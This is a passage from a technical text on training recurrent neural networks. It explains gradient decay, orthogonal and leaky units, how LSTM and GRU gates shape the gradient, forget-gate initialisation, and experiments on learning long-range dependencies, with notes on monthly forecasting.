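The error signal also keeps its length if each unit simply copies its old value. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, start training with W equal to the identity matrix and all biases at zero. They replace tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, a) for an input a and so has a slope of 1 for positive inputs. The update at the start of training is

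h_t = max(0, h_{t−1} + U x_t)

Each unit keeps a running total, and the error signal passes back through every active unit at full strength.

In the adding problem, a network must output the sum of two marked numbers in a long random sequence. The identity network did about as well as an LSTM on sequences of up to 400 steps, whereas Le and colleagues found no settings that made a tanh network work at 200 steps or more. They also tested the networks on handwritten digits from MNIST, feeding in each image's 784 pixels one at a time. The identity network had an error of 3%, and the LSTM 34%. But the LSTM was probably badly tuned, since an LSTM in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2015) had an error of 1.8% on the same task.

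Nothing keeps W at the identity once training begins, and small departures matter over long sequences. Over 784 steps, the error signal of an active unit is multiplied by about 2,400 if W grows to 1.01 times the identity, and by about 0.0004 if it shrinks to 0.99 times. For the digits, Le and colleagues needed a learning rate of only 10⁻⁸. Arjovsky and colleagues found the identity network very unstable, and it failed on the adding problem at every length they tried. They blame their higher learning rate of 0.001, but Le and colleagues had used 0.01 on the adding problem. The two groups also used different training algorithms, which may explain the disagreement better.

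A network that keeps a running total of its inputs has trouble discarding old ones. In a speech recognition test, starting from the full identity slowed training, gave worse results and sometimes made training diverge. Le and colleagues suggest that the network kept adding up similar sounds instead of responding to the current one. They started from 0.01 times the identity instead, which gives the network almost no memory at first. A five-layer network started this way had a test error of 33.8%, compared with 36.2% for a five-layer LSTM.

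*Improving performance of recurrent neural network with relu nonlinearity* (2015) proposes an initial W that reduces the effect of small input disturbances. This raised test accuracy on recognising actions in videos from 67% to 75.2%, but an LSTM reached 78.5%.

### Orthogonal and unitary weights

An orthogonal matrix, defined by WᵀW = I, rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. A unitary matrix does the same for vectors of complex numbers. Both kinds of matrix have singular values that all equal 1, so W itself cannot shrink or stretch the error signal. Unlike initializing W to the identity, constraining it to be orthogonal or unitary preserves this property throughout training.

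Arjovsky and colleagues prove that gradients cannot explode in a network with orthogonal weights and ReLUs. They cannot rule out vanishing gradients, because inactive units block part of the error signal. At the start of training, their unitary network passed the signal back without weakening it. After 100 updates, the signal decayed the further back it travelled, though less than in the other networks they tested. With tanh units, the signal can still shrink wherever the slope is below 1, even if W is orthogonal.

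The unitary network's best result came on the copying task, in which a network reads ten symbols followed by many blanks and then reproduces the symbols. It solved the task with delays of up to 500 steps, while an LSTM did better than guessing without memory only at a delay of 100. On the digits, the unitary network was less accurate than the LSTM when the pixels came in order (95.1% against 98.2%) but more accurate when they came in a fixed random order (91.4% against 88%). Shuffling moves related pixels far apart, so long memory matters more.

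Keeping W unitary is difficult because an ordinary gradient step produces a matrix that is no longer unitary. Arjovsky and colleagues solved this by building W from simple unitary pieces. That construction has only 7n parameters for n hidden units, so it can't represent every unitary matrix once n exceeds 7 (*Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform*, 2018). Later methods removed this limit. *Geometric Optimisation on Manifolds with Applications to Deep Learning* (Lezcano Casado, 2021) describes a library that adds such constraints with one extra line of code, and the ideas behind it went into PyTorch.

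Exact orthogonality is less clearly helpful. In *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017), Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues let the singular values of W vary within a chosen distance of 1. The table gives their results for tanh networks on the digits and on predicting the next character in English sentences. The text results are in bits per character, where lower is better.

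| Network | Digits, pixels in order | Digits, pixels shuffled | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly orthogonal | 77.2% | 83.6% | 2.20 |
| Singular values from 0.9 to 1.1 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.24 |
| Orthogonal only at the start | 93.2% | 90.5% | 2.34 |
| Ordinary random start | 66.7% | 79.3% | 2.34 |
| LSTM | 97.3% | 92.6% | 1.64 |

Starting with an orthogonal W clearly helped on the digits, but keeping it orthogonal hurt. The researchers suspected that strict orthogonality limits what the network can represent, but another of their tests suggests a simpler cause, at least for the digits. When they multiplied the input to tanh by 1.05, the exactly orthogonal network nearly matched the best result, probably because the extra 5% offset the shrinking caused by tanh. Similarly, *Complex Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks (ceRNNs)* (2019) reports that a network did just as well on the copying task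 after its designers dropped part of the unitary constraint.

Forgetting is a more fundamental difficulty, because a rotation never erases anything. The network could cancel an old rotation only by choosing a new one that depends on it. Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues tested this in *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units* (2017) with two tasks, each 200 steps long. In the copying task, a unitary network succeeded within hundreds of updates, while a GRU and an LSTM did no better than the baseline. In the denoising task, the ten symbols to be copied were scattered among noise symbols that the network had to ignore, and the GRU succeeded while the unitary network stayed at the baseline. A network with both gates and an orthogonal matrix solved both tasks.

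Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, loosen the constraint in another way. They keep the eigenvalues close to 1 in size but let the eigenvectors depart from right angles, so the network can briefly amplify or compress its state. Gradients can then grow, but polynomially rather than exponentially if the eigenvalues are exactly 1 in size. For example, after 50 multiplications, the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) has 5 in its upper right corner, whereas an eigenvalue of 1.1 would give growth of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The looser network matched orthogonal ones on memory tasks and did better on tasks that required continual computation, but it used about n²/2 more parameters.

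### Leaky units

A leaky unit keeps a fixed share α of its old state and takes the rest from the usual update:

h_t = α h_{t−1} + (1 − α) tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

The Jacobian is αI + (1 − α)D_t W, where I is the identity matrix. Its first term gives the error signal a path back that bypasses W and tanh. With α = 0.95, this path retains 8% of the signal after 50 steps.

The same α also limits how quickly the unit responds. At α = 0.95, new information makes up only 5% of the state at each step, so a sudden jump in sales would barely change it. Pascanu and colleagues therefore consider leaky units better suited to slow changes than fast ones. If W and b are zero, U is 1 and tanh is removed, the formula becomes simple exponential smoothing, which has the same trade-off between a stable forecast and a quick reaction.

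A network can mix fast and slow units by learning a separate leak rate for each. *Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks* (2026) compares such networks with ones whose units all share a single learned rate. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also trains the rates and describes the leaky network as "a standard model in computational neuroscience". After training, however, each unit forgets at a fixed rate, whatever the input. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes the LSTM's forget gate as an adaptive version of this leak rate.

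### Why the plain network still lost ground

Clipping works equally well on gated networks, so it was no reason to keep the plain one. Jing and colleagues note that LSTMs and GRUs usually need it too. The other repairs mostly set in advance how much of a sequence the network retains, but real data usually require it to remember some inputs and discard others. In the comparison by Vorontsov and colleagues, the LSTM did much better on text than every plain network. That LSTM had as many hidden units as the plain networks, and so roughly four times as many weights, which may account for part of its lead.

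Convenience was probably another reason gated networks replaced plain ones. Repairing a plain network required very low learning rates, special matrix updates or a penalty whose strength had to suit the task. In 2019, Rusch, Pearson and Zygalakis wrote in *Constructing Gradient Controllable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hamiltonian Dynamics* that people generally avoided plain networks for learning from sequences. However, none of the experiments above used business or economic forecasting data, and many involved hundreds of steps, so they do not show that a repaired plain network would forecast a monthly series with 60 values less accurately than a gated one.

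Recent work has revived interest in nonlinear recurrent networks by making them faster to train. Normally a program must compute the hidden states one after another. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats all the states as unknowns in one large system of equations and solves it by Newton's method, which improves a guess for every time step in parallel. This makes training feasible at the scale of large language models. But *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) points out that such methods reproduce the network's forward and backward passes exactly, so any vanishing or exploding gradients remain. These methods can also work poorly near the edge of stability, where disturbances neither fade nor grow, and norm-preserving repairs deliberately bring a network close to that edge.

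## How gates change the path of the gradient

A leaky unit discards information at the same rate regardless of its input, and a network with orthogonal weights cannot easily discard any. The LSTM also starts from a unit that retains its value, but adds gates that depend on the current input and hidden state, so the network can store a value at one step, protect it for many steps and use it later. The first LSTM had two gates. The forget gate, which largely determines how fast the gradient decays in current versions, came three years later.

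### A self-connection fixed at 1

In a unit whose only connection leads back to itself, with weight w and activation function φ, each step back multiplies the error signal by wφ′(a), where a is the unit's total input. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) looked for a unit in which this factor is always 1. The slope of φ must then be 1/w everywhere, so φ must be linear. They chose φ(a) = a and w = 1, which makes the unit copy its value from one step to the next. An error signal can then travel back through any number of steps without changing size. They called this loop the "constant error carrousel". Its weight stays fixed during training, whereas the identity network of Le and colleagues only starts with such weights, and training can change them.

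The loop needs incoming and outgoing connections to be useful, and each creates a conflict. Suppose the unit should store a symbol at the start of a sequence and ignore the same symbol later. Both steps use the same input weight, so the error signal pushes that weight up at one step and down at the other. Similarly, the outgoing weight must pass the stored value on when it is relevant to the output and keep it from disturbing other units the rest of the time. Hochreiter mentions an earlier unit, from 1993, that added scaled new input to its old value. It avoided vanishing gradients, but later irrelevant inputs corrupted the stored value.

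### Input and output gates

The 1997 design puts one gate before the loop and another after it. For a single memory cell, in the notation now usual,

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t g(a_t)

h_t = o_t q(c_t)

Here c_t is the cell state, a_t is a weighted sum of the inputs and the hidden layer's previous outputs, and g and q are S-shaped functions, with g ranging from −2 to 2 and q from −1 to 1. The input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are sigmoids of their own weighted sums, so both lie between 0 and 1. An input gate near 0 keeps new information out of the cell, and an output gate near 0 keeps the cell's contents from reaching the rest of the network.

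Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also truncated the gradient. An error that reaches a gate or the cell's input changes the weights leading into it but travels no further back in time. Only errors inside the loop continue, and the derivative of c_t with respect to c_{t−1} there is exactly 1. The output gate and the slope of q scale the error once as it enters the cell, and the input gate or its slope, depending on the route, scales it once as it leaves. Neither scaling depends on how many steps the error travels in between. Using the full gradient made no significant difference in a few experiments, because errors outside the loop vanished quickly anyway.

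If the inputs to a cell that only adds mostly have the same sign, c_t drifts away from 0 towards the flat part of q. The slope of q falls from 0.5 at c_t = 0 to 0.00009 at c_t = 10, where almost no error can enter the cell. To slow the drift early in training, the researchers gave the input gates negative biases. The biases they used for one task, −3 and −6, start the gates at about 0.05 and 0.002.

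Early in training, a network can also reduce its error by using a memory cell as a constant, without storing anything in it. Giving the output gates negative biases of different sizes discourages this, because the cells then come into use one after another.

### Time lags in the 1997 experiments

The simplest test with a long lag was to predict a sequence's last symbol from its first. Backpropagation through time had failed this test at a lag of 100 steps, but the LSTM succeeded in all 18 trials at that lag, after an average of 5,040 training sequences.

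The longest lag was in a harder version, where an x or y near the start of the sequence determined the correct answer and at least 1,000 random distractor symbols followed before the network had to answer. The table lists this and other tasks from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, with the minimum number of steps between the last relevant input and the answer.

| Task | Minimum lag | Training sequences until success |
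|---|---|---|
| Recall x or y after distractors | about 1,000 | 49,000 |
| Add two marked numbers | 500 | 853,000 |
| Multiply two marked numbers | 50 | 1,273,000 |
| Report the order of two symbols | 40 | 31,390 |
| Report the order of three symbols | 24 | 571,100 |

On the recall task, increasing the lag from 50 to 1,000 raised the number of training sequences the LSTM needed only from 30,000 to 49,000, as long as the number of different distractor symbols grew with the lag. With only 50 different distractors at the longer lag, it needed 203,000. The researchers explain that each distractor then appeared more often, which made the weights oscillate.

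The multiplication task tested whether the LSTM had solved the addition task only because its cells naturally add. It solved the multiplication task too, but at a lag of 50 it needed about 17 times as many sequences as it had for addition.

These lags were far longer than plain networks had handled with ordinary training. But the researchers did not run plain networks on the harder tasks, because those networks had already failed at lags of 10. Later work showed that some modified plain networks could also handle sequences of hundreds of steps without gates.

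Some older tests of long memory were also too easy. The LSTM learned to recognise which of two patterns began a sequence of 1,000 steps, a task from Bengio and colleagues' 1994 paper, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that trying random weights until a network worked solved it faster. For the tasks in the table, a program generated new random sequences throughout training. A forecaster with 60 monthly values cannot generate hundreds of thousands more examples from the same process. The results show that the LSTM can bridge long lags, but not that it can learn to do so from little data.

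### The forget gate

In nearly all these experiments, the program reset every cell to zero between sequences. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) removed those resets by joining the sequences from standard benchmark problems into one continuous stream. Every algorithm they tested failed, including the LSTM. They explain that without resets, a cell's state may grow indefinitely until the network breaks down.

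Their solution was to replace the fixed weight of 1 with a forget gate f_t, so the cell can learn when to reset itself:

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g(a_t)

The name "forget gate" is slightly misleading, since a value near 1 means keep and a value near 0 means forget. With forget gates, the LSTM easily solved the continuous problems. However, the loop no longer preserves the error signal automatically, because the gate's value, f_t, can be well below 1.

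### The modern LSTM, with numbers

The version of the LSTM in general use has three gates and a candidate value, c̃_t, which is the new information the cell could store:

f_t = σ(W_f h_{t−1} + U_f x_t + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i h_{t−1} + U_i x_t + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o h_{t−1} + U_o x_t + b_o)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c h_{t−1} + U_c x_t + b_c)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate and each gate have their own weights and bias, so an LSTM has roughly four times as many parameters as a simple recurrent network with the same number of hidden units.

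The next table follows one cell, starting from c_0 = 0. A real network would compute the gate values and candidates from the equations above, but here they are chosen to show a value being written, held, read and erased.

| Step | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state | Output gate | Output h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, write | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.760 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| 2, hold | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.743 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
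| 3, hold | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.742 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| 4, hold | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.730 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 5, read | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.589 |
| 6, erase | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.000 |

At step 2, for example, the new state is 0.99 × 0.760 + 0.01 × (−0.9) = 0.743. The state is still 0.725 at step 5, although the candidates in between were large and changed sign. If the forget and input gates had both stayed at 1, the state at step 5 would have been 0.3, the sum of the first five candidates, and the original value could not have been recovered from it.

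The plain network that Bengio and colleagues analysed in 1994 resists noise by contracting its state, which also shrinks the gradient. An LSTM can keep most disturbances out by closing the input gate, so its stored state does not need to contract much. If the forget gate is exactly 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell copies its value and is not a hyperbolic attractor, so the 1994 theorem does not cover this case.

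### The derivative of the cell state

If the gates and candidate stay fixed while c_{t−1} changes slightly, the cell equation gives

∂c_t/∂c_{t−1} = f_t

for each cell. Over n steps, the factor along this direct path is the product of the forget-gate values:

f_t × f_{t−1} × … × f_{t−n+1}

This product contains no recurrent weight matrix and no slope of tanh. In the example, the factor from step 5 back to step 1 is 0.99⁴, or 0.96. A plain tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.25, settled at a nonzero steady state, would retain about 15% of the error signal over the same distance.

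If the forget gate stays constant at f, the signal halves every ln 2 / (−ln f) steps. This half-life is about 69 steps for f = 0.99 and 6.6 for f = 0.9. The decay is still exponential, but training can make it slow enough for the lags that matter. Since f cannot exceed 1, the direct path cannot make the gradient explode.

The direct path is only part of the derivative, because c_{t−1} also affects h_{t−1}, which feeds into the next step's gates and candidate. For one cell, with the earlier hidden state held fixed, the one-step derivative is

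f_t + o_{t−1}(1 − tanh² c_{t−1}) × [c_{t−1} f_t(1 − f_t)w_f + c̃_t i_t(1 − i_t)w_i + i_t(1 − c̃_t²)w_c]

where w_f, w_i and w_c are the recurrent weights into the forget gate, input gate and candidate. The terms in the square brackets are the effects through each of these. In a full layer, the weights become matrices, and the complete Jacobian has to cover both c_t and h_t because the output gate also depends on the previous hidden state.

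These extra paths can greatly change the gradient. Suppose a cell stays at 0 with no input, its candidate is 0, its forget gate is 0.9 and its other two gates are 0.5. The first two terms in the brackets are then zero, and the derivative is 0.9 + 0.25w_c. The direct path alone would multiply the gradient by 0.9 at each step back, leaving 12% after 20 steps. If w_c is 2, the factor per step is 1.4, and the gradient grows about 840 times over 20 steps. If w_c is −2, the factor is 0.4, and almost nothing remains after 20 steps.

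The 1997 training method cut these side paths out of the gradient, so its guarantee of constant error flow does not apply to an LSTM trained with the full gradient. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) show that the Jacobian of a GRU-style unit contains only the gate values if neither the gates nor the candidate depends on the previous hidden state, as in some recent simplified designs. They also stress that a network must first learn useful gate values.

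### Starting with the forget gate open

At the start of training, the weights are usually small, so the bias largely determines the gate's value. With a bias of 0, the forget gate starts near 0.5, so the direct path halves the error signal at every step. After 20 steps, about one millionth of the signal is left. A positive bias opens the gate before the network has learned anything about the data.

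| Initial bias | Gate value | Signal left after 12 steps | Signal left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

A bias of 1 lets through about 2,000 times as much signal over 20 steps as a bias of 0. But even with a bias of 1, only 2% remains after 12 steps, so a network for monthly data may need a higher bias if it must learn a yearly pattern through its hidden state. Training can later change the bias, but if the signal from a distant step is too weak at first, the network may never learn to retain it.

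### Gate values as time scales

A suitable starting bias for the forget gate depends on how long the network needs to remember. With a constant forget gate f, a stored value falls to roughly 37% of its size after 1/(1 − f) steps, if f is close to 1. This forgetting time is about 100 steps for f = 0.99 and 10 steps for f = 0.9. A forgetting time of T steps requires f = 1 − 1/T, which corresponds to a bias of ln(T − 1). For T = 12, the gate starts at 0.917 and the bias is 2.40.

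Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, turn this into a starting rule called chrono initialisation. If the longest dependence in the data is about T_max steps, each forget-gate bias starts at

b_f = ln(u), with u drawn uniformly between 1 and T_max − 1

and the matching input-gate bias starts at −b_f. Different cells then start with different forgetting times, from 2 steps up to T_max. The opposite biases make the two gates add up to about 1 at first, so a cell that forgets slowly also takes in new information slowly. As *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) points out, this applies only at the start, and training can change the two biases independently.

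Tallec and Ollivier compared chrono initialisation with a forget-gate bias of 1. On the copying task, chrono initialisation did much better at delays of 500 and 2,000 steps. When the delay varied randomly, the two methods were equally good for delays of up to 500 steps, but chrono initialisation was much better for delays of up to 1,000. It also learned the adding problem seven times faster on sequences of 750 steps.

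The gains on real data were small. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 95.4% to 96.3% with the pixels shuffled, and showed no clear difference with the pixels in order. On a large text dataset, the result improved from 1.38 to 1.37 bits per character. Tallec and Ollivier suggest that recent characters matter most in text, so a longer initial memory helps little. It could also help little in a forecaster whose input window already contains a full year.

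### Why a changing pace calls for gates

The same paper argues that gates follow from the requirement that a network able to model a process should also be able to model it when it runs more slowly or at a varying pace. A plain network does not meet this requirement. Inserting a few zeros between the elements of a sequence can make an easy task impossible for it to learn.

The derivation starts with a continuous-time version of the plain network:

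dh/dt = tanh(W h + U x + b) − h

Moving forward by one unit of time, and treating the right-hand side as constant during that step, gives h_{t+1} = tanh(W h_t + U x_t + b), the usual update. Now suppose the process runs at a fraction α of its original speed. The hidden state should change at the same fraction of its original speed, so the right-hand side is multiplied by α. One unit step then gives

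h_{t+1} = (1 − α)h_t + α tanh(W h_t + U x_t + b)

This is a leaky unit that keeps a share 1 − α of its old state at each step. If the process takes ten times as long, α is 0.1 and the unit keeps 90%.

If the pace varies, α must vary too. The network doesn't know the pace in advance, so it has to estimate it from the inputs seen so far. Replacing α with a learned function g_t, which depends on those inputs, gives

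h_{t+1} = (1 − g_t)h_t + g_t tanh(W h_t + U x_t + b)

Here g_t acts as an input gate and 1 − g_t as a forget gate. Both must lie between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid is a suitable way to compute g_t. If each unit has its own gate, units in the same network can operate on different time scales.

A real gate can represent only some changes of pace, so Tallec and Ollivier call the property "quasi-invariance". The argument also holds only when the process slows down relative to the original. If the process speeds up so much that important changes fall between two observations, the network never receives the information it needs, as *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) also notes. For example, no gate can recover what happened within a month from monthly totals.

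Tallec and Ollivier tested the theory on a task whose only difficulty was the pace of the input. The network had to output the previous character in a random sequence in which each character was repeated several times. All the networks had 64 hidden units and trained on 50,000 sequences of 500 steps. Both leaky and gated networks solved the task perfectly when every character appeared the same number of times, but only the gated networks did when the number of repeats varied randomly. Plain networks did clearly worse than gated ones even at moderate numbers of repeats.

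In a separate test, the researchers trained networks on 1 to 50 repeats per character and then tested them on many more. Gated networks did better overall, but their accuracy fell faster than that of plain networks once the repeats were eight to ten times as long as in training.

*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews two later theoretical analyses of the LSTM, one based on its Jacobian, and reports that both give the forget gate a central role in setting the network's effective time scale.

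### The GRU

Cho and colleagues' gated recurrent unit has two gates and no separate cell state. Its equations are

z_t = σ(W_z h_{t−1} + U_z x_t + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r h_{t−1} + U_r x_t + b_r)

h̃_t = tanh(W(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + U x_t + b)

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

The update gate z_t sets how much of the old state to keep, and the candidate h̃_t supplies the rest. The reset gate r_t controls how much the old state influences the candidate. If r_t is near 0, the network computes the candidate almost as if the sequence had just started. If r_t is fixed at 1, the GRU becomes the gated unit that Tallec and Ollivier derive, where z_t = 1 − g_t.

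Some papers swap the roles of z_t and 1 − z_t. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses a z_t near 1 to mean overwrite. A positive bias meant to make the network forget slowly would make it forget quickly if copied to the opposite convention.

The derivative of h_t with respect to h_{t−1} along the direct path is z_t, so an update gate of 0.99 gives the same half-life of 69 steps as an LSTM forget gate of 0.99. As in the LSTM, the gradient also flows through the gates and the candidate.

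The GRU drops the LSTM's output gate, so it always passes its whole state to the rest of the network. It also replaces the separate forget and input gates with a single gate, so it can't keep all of its old state and add new information at full strength. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range if it starts there. An LSTM cell with its forget and input gates near 1 can keep a running total. If it starts at 0 and adds 0.5 at each step, its state reaches 10 after 20 steps. This is useful for counting but can cause the drift that the forget gate was meant to control.

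### Comparing the cells in 2014 and 2015

Chung and colleagues compared plain tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs on music and speech. The networks predicted the next notes in four music collections. On two speech datasets, they read 20 successive values of the raw audio signal and predicted the next 10, which resembles forecasting with a moving window. One speech dataset had 7,230 sequences of 500 steps, and the other had 800 sequences of 8,000 steps.

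The researchers gave the three types of network about the same number of parameters. The music networks had about 20,000 parameters, which allowed 100 plain units, 46 GRU units or 36 LSTM units. The speech networks had about 169,000, which allowed 400 plain units, 227 GRU units or 195 LSTM units. The researchers kept the networks small to limit overfitting, clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1 and used validation data to choose each learning rate from ten random candidates. The table gives the average negative log-probability on the test data, where lower is better, with the training result in brackets.

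| Dataset | Plain tanh | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham | 3.13 (3.22) | 3.23 (2.79) | 3.20 (3.08) |
| JSB Chorales | 9.10 (8.82) | 8.54 (6.94) | 8.67 (8.15) |
| MuseData | 6.23 (5.64) | 5.99 (5.06) | 6.23 (5.18) |
| Piano-midi | 9.03 (5.64) | 8.82 (4.93) | 9.03 (6.49) |
| Speech, 500 steps | 6.44 (6.29) | 3.59 (2.31) | 2.70 (1.44) |
| Speech, 8,000 steps | 7.62 (7.61) | 0.88 (0.38) | 1.26 (0.80) |

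The gated networks did far better on speech. The plain network did almost as badly on the training data as on the test data, so overfitting can't explain its poor results. It also stopped improving early in training. These results are consistent with vanishing gradients, and clipping makes exploding gradients a less likely cause. However, the experiment did not measure how the error signal changed with distance.

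The music results show that a better fit to the training data can fail to improve predictions. On JSB Chorales, the GRU beat the plain network by 1.88 on the training data but by only 0.56 on the test data. On Nottingham, the GRU had the best training result and the worst test result. The networks differed little overall on the music test sets, and Chung and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. They could not say whether the GRU or the LSTM was better in general.

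A larger search the next year suggested that initialisation can matter as much as the choice between the LSTM and the GRU. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, evaluated more than 10,000 recurrent architectures and found one that beat both designs on some tasks but not all. Adding a bias of 1 to the LSTM's forget gate closed the gap between the LSTM and the GRU. Chung and colleagues do not report the forget-gate bias they used, so differences in initialisation may have contributed to the GRU's lead on some of their datasets.

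## What gating leaves unsolved

A forget gate near 1 gives the error signal a direct path back through time, but the network must first learn when to hold the gate there. Even with well-chosen gates, a long memory can make the output very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Neither a simple recurrent network nor an LSTM has long memory by the statistical definition.

### The gradient that trains the gates

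The usual explanation of gated networks is that gates let an error signal survive a long sequence, but the network has to learn its gate values from that same signal. Fan and colleagues compare this to explaining sight with a homunculus, an imaginary little person inside the head, without explaining how the little person sees.

The difficulty shows up in the gradient for a gate. In a GRU, h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t. With g_t again standing for the derivative of the loss with respect to h_t, and the other inputs to the update held fixed,

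∂L/∂z_t = g_t ⊙ (h_{t−1} − h̃_t)

The bracket is the difference between keeping the old state and overwriting it. If the loss depends only on the final state h_T, then

g_t = J_{t+1}ᵀ J_{t+2}ᵀ ⋯ J_Tᵀ g_T

so the gradient for an early gate contains the same long product of Jacobians that makes gradients vanish in a plain network. The gate is also a sigmoid, which multiplies the gradient for its weights by z_t(1 − z_t). This factor is at most 0.25, and it is only 0.0099 when z_t is 0.99. The LSTM has the same problem, since ∂L/∂f_t = ∂L/∂c_t ⊙ c_{t−1}, and the derivative for c_t also has to travel back from the end of the sequence.

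minGRU and minLSTM remove the previous hidden state from the gates and candidate, but their gradients can still vanish because the product of gate values can shrink toward zero. Over 100 steps, gates of 0.5 leave about 10⁻³⁰ of the error signal, while gates of 0.99 leave 37%. The network therefore gets a useful gradient for its early gates only once they are nearly right.

The gates can still learn to handle long gaps, even though the error signal weakens over them, because they use the same weights at every step. The gradient for those weights is a sum over all steps and all training examples. If some examples have their relevant inputs near the end, where the error signal is still strong, they can train the gates to keep relevant inputs and ignore the rest. The same gates then operate in examples with longer gaps.

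### Tests with short and long gaps

Fan and colleagues tested this idea on a variant of the exclusive-or problem. Each sequence contains two informative symbols, both from the group {0, 1} or both from the group {2, 3}, among random distractors. The network must identify the group and whether the two symbols are equal, which gives four classes. A network scores 50% if it identifies the group from the last symbol but guesses whether the two are equal.

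The informative symbols are the first and last in the long-range examples, while both are among the last ten in the short-range examples, which have the same total length. Every validation and test example is long-range. The researchers used 1,000 training examples per class and ran each setting 25 times, combining five random starts with five random datasets.

When all the training examples were long-range, every type of network learned the task on short sequences. As the sequences grew longer, the plain network failed first, and then the GRU and LSTM also fell to about 50%. When 20% of the training examples were short-range, the GRU and LSTM averaged about 90% or more at all lengths tested. The plain network stayed near 50% on long sequences, even with 24 hidden units instead of 10.

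Part of what the gates learned carried over to symbols that never appeared in short-range examples. When only the group {2, 3} had short-range examples, accuracy on {0, 1} still rose to roughly 70–85% on longer sequences. Both groups share the same distractors, so learning to hold a value past them helps with both, but the network must still learn to store each group's symbols and learn their labels.

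Fan and colleagues also followed individual GRU runs on a two-class version with 100 steps. With only long-range examples, training accuracy rose slowly to about 70% while validation accuracy stayed near 50%, so the network was memorising examples without learning the rule. The largest gradient at the early steps was about 10⁻¹². With 40% short-range examples, validation accuracy stayed near 50% at first, then jumped to 100% after around 60 passes through the training data (epochs). Gradients at the early steps peaked between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ in that run. The update gate had become larger for distractors and smaller for informative symbols, as the task requires.

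Besides the proportion of short-range examples, the length of the final stretch containing the informative symbols also mattered. At 100 steps, a very short stretch worked poorly because few distractors came between or after the symbols, so the gates had little practice at ignoring distractors. A very long stretch also worked poorly because the gaps became long again.

Two newer designs, Mamba and xLSTM, had mixed results in the comparison. Mamba is a recurrent model with a mostly linear update whose rate of forgetting depends on the input, and xLSTM is an extended LSTM with exponential gates, which some recent forecasters use. On the two-class task with only long-range examples, both averaged above 80% at every length, though some runs failed, while the LSTM, minGRU and minLSTM fell towards 50%. When 40% of the examples were short-range, minGRU and minLSTM scored 100% in every run at every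 length, and the LSTM was perfect up to 80 steps and scored about 85–95% beyond that. With this mix, the simpler gated networks matched or beat Mamba and xLSTM.

Fan and colleagues say they cannot explain why Mamba and xLSTM learn more reliably from long-range examples. They also did not isolate what causes learning to succeed. Stronger early gradients accompanied success, but they might be a result of learning as well as a condition for it. The researchers do not know how to find or add suitable short-range examples in large real datasets.

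Initial gate values may account for some of the failures. The GRU and LSTM started with small random biases, so their gates began near 0.5, where the direct path quickly loses the signal. Tallec and Ollivier had trained LSTMs on much longer delays using chrono initialisation, but these experiments did not use it. Mamba's initial settings made its state fade slowly, and xLSTM had its own scheme for initial biases. The original 1997 LSTM also learned from data in which every example had a long lag, but its self-connection was fixed at 1, so it had no forget gate to learn.

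The experiments suggest that a dependence is easier to learn if the data also contain it at shorter distances. The level of a sales series has this property, since last month's level and last year's level both help to predict the next value. A yearly pattern in monthly data lacks it, because successive Januaries are 12 months apart. An input window that covers a full year avoids this problem.

A weak gradient also has to be distinguishable from random variation between training examples. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) treats gates as setting an effective learning rate for each lag and examines whether the signal at that lag is statistically detectable. A short series has few examples to average out the random variation, so a distant signal could be undetectable even if it has not vanished.

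### Why long memories are sensitive

Zucchet and Orvieto's "curse of memory", described in *Recurrent neural networks*, can make training difficult even when no Jacobian exceeds 1. To measure the effect, take the linear unit

h_t = a h_{t−1} + x_t

with a between 0 and 1. Let the inputs be white noise, meaning independent random values with mean 0 and, here, variance 1. If the unit has been running for a long time, its state and the derivative of that state are

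h_t = Σ_{n≥0} aⁿ x_{t−n}

dh_t/da = Σ_{n≥1} n aⁿ⁻¹ x_{t−n}

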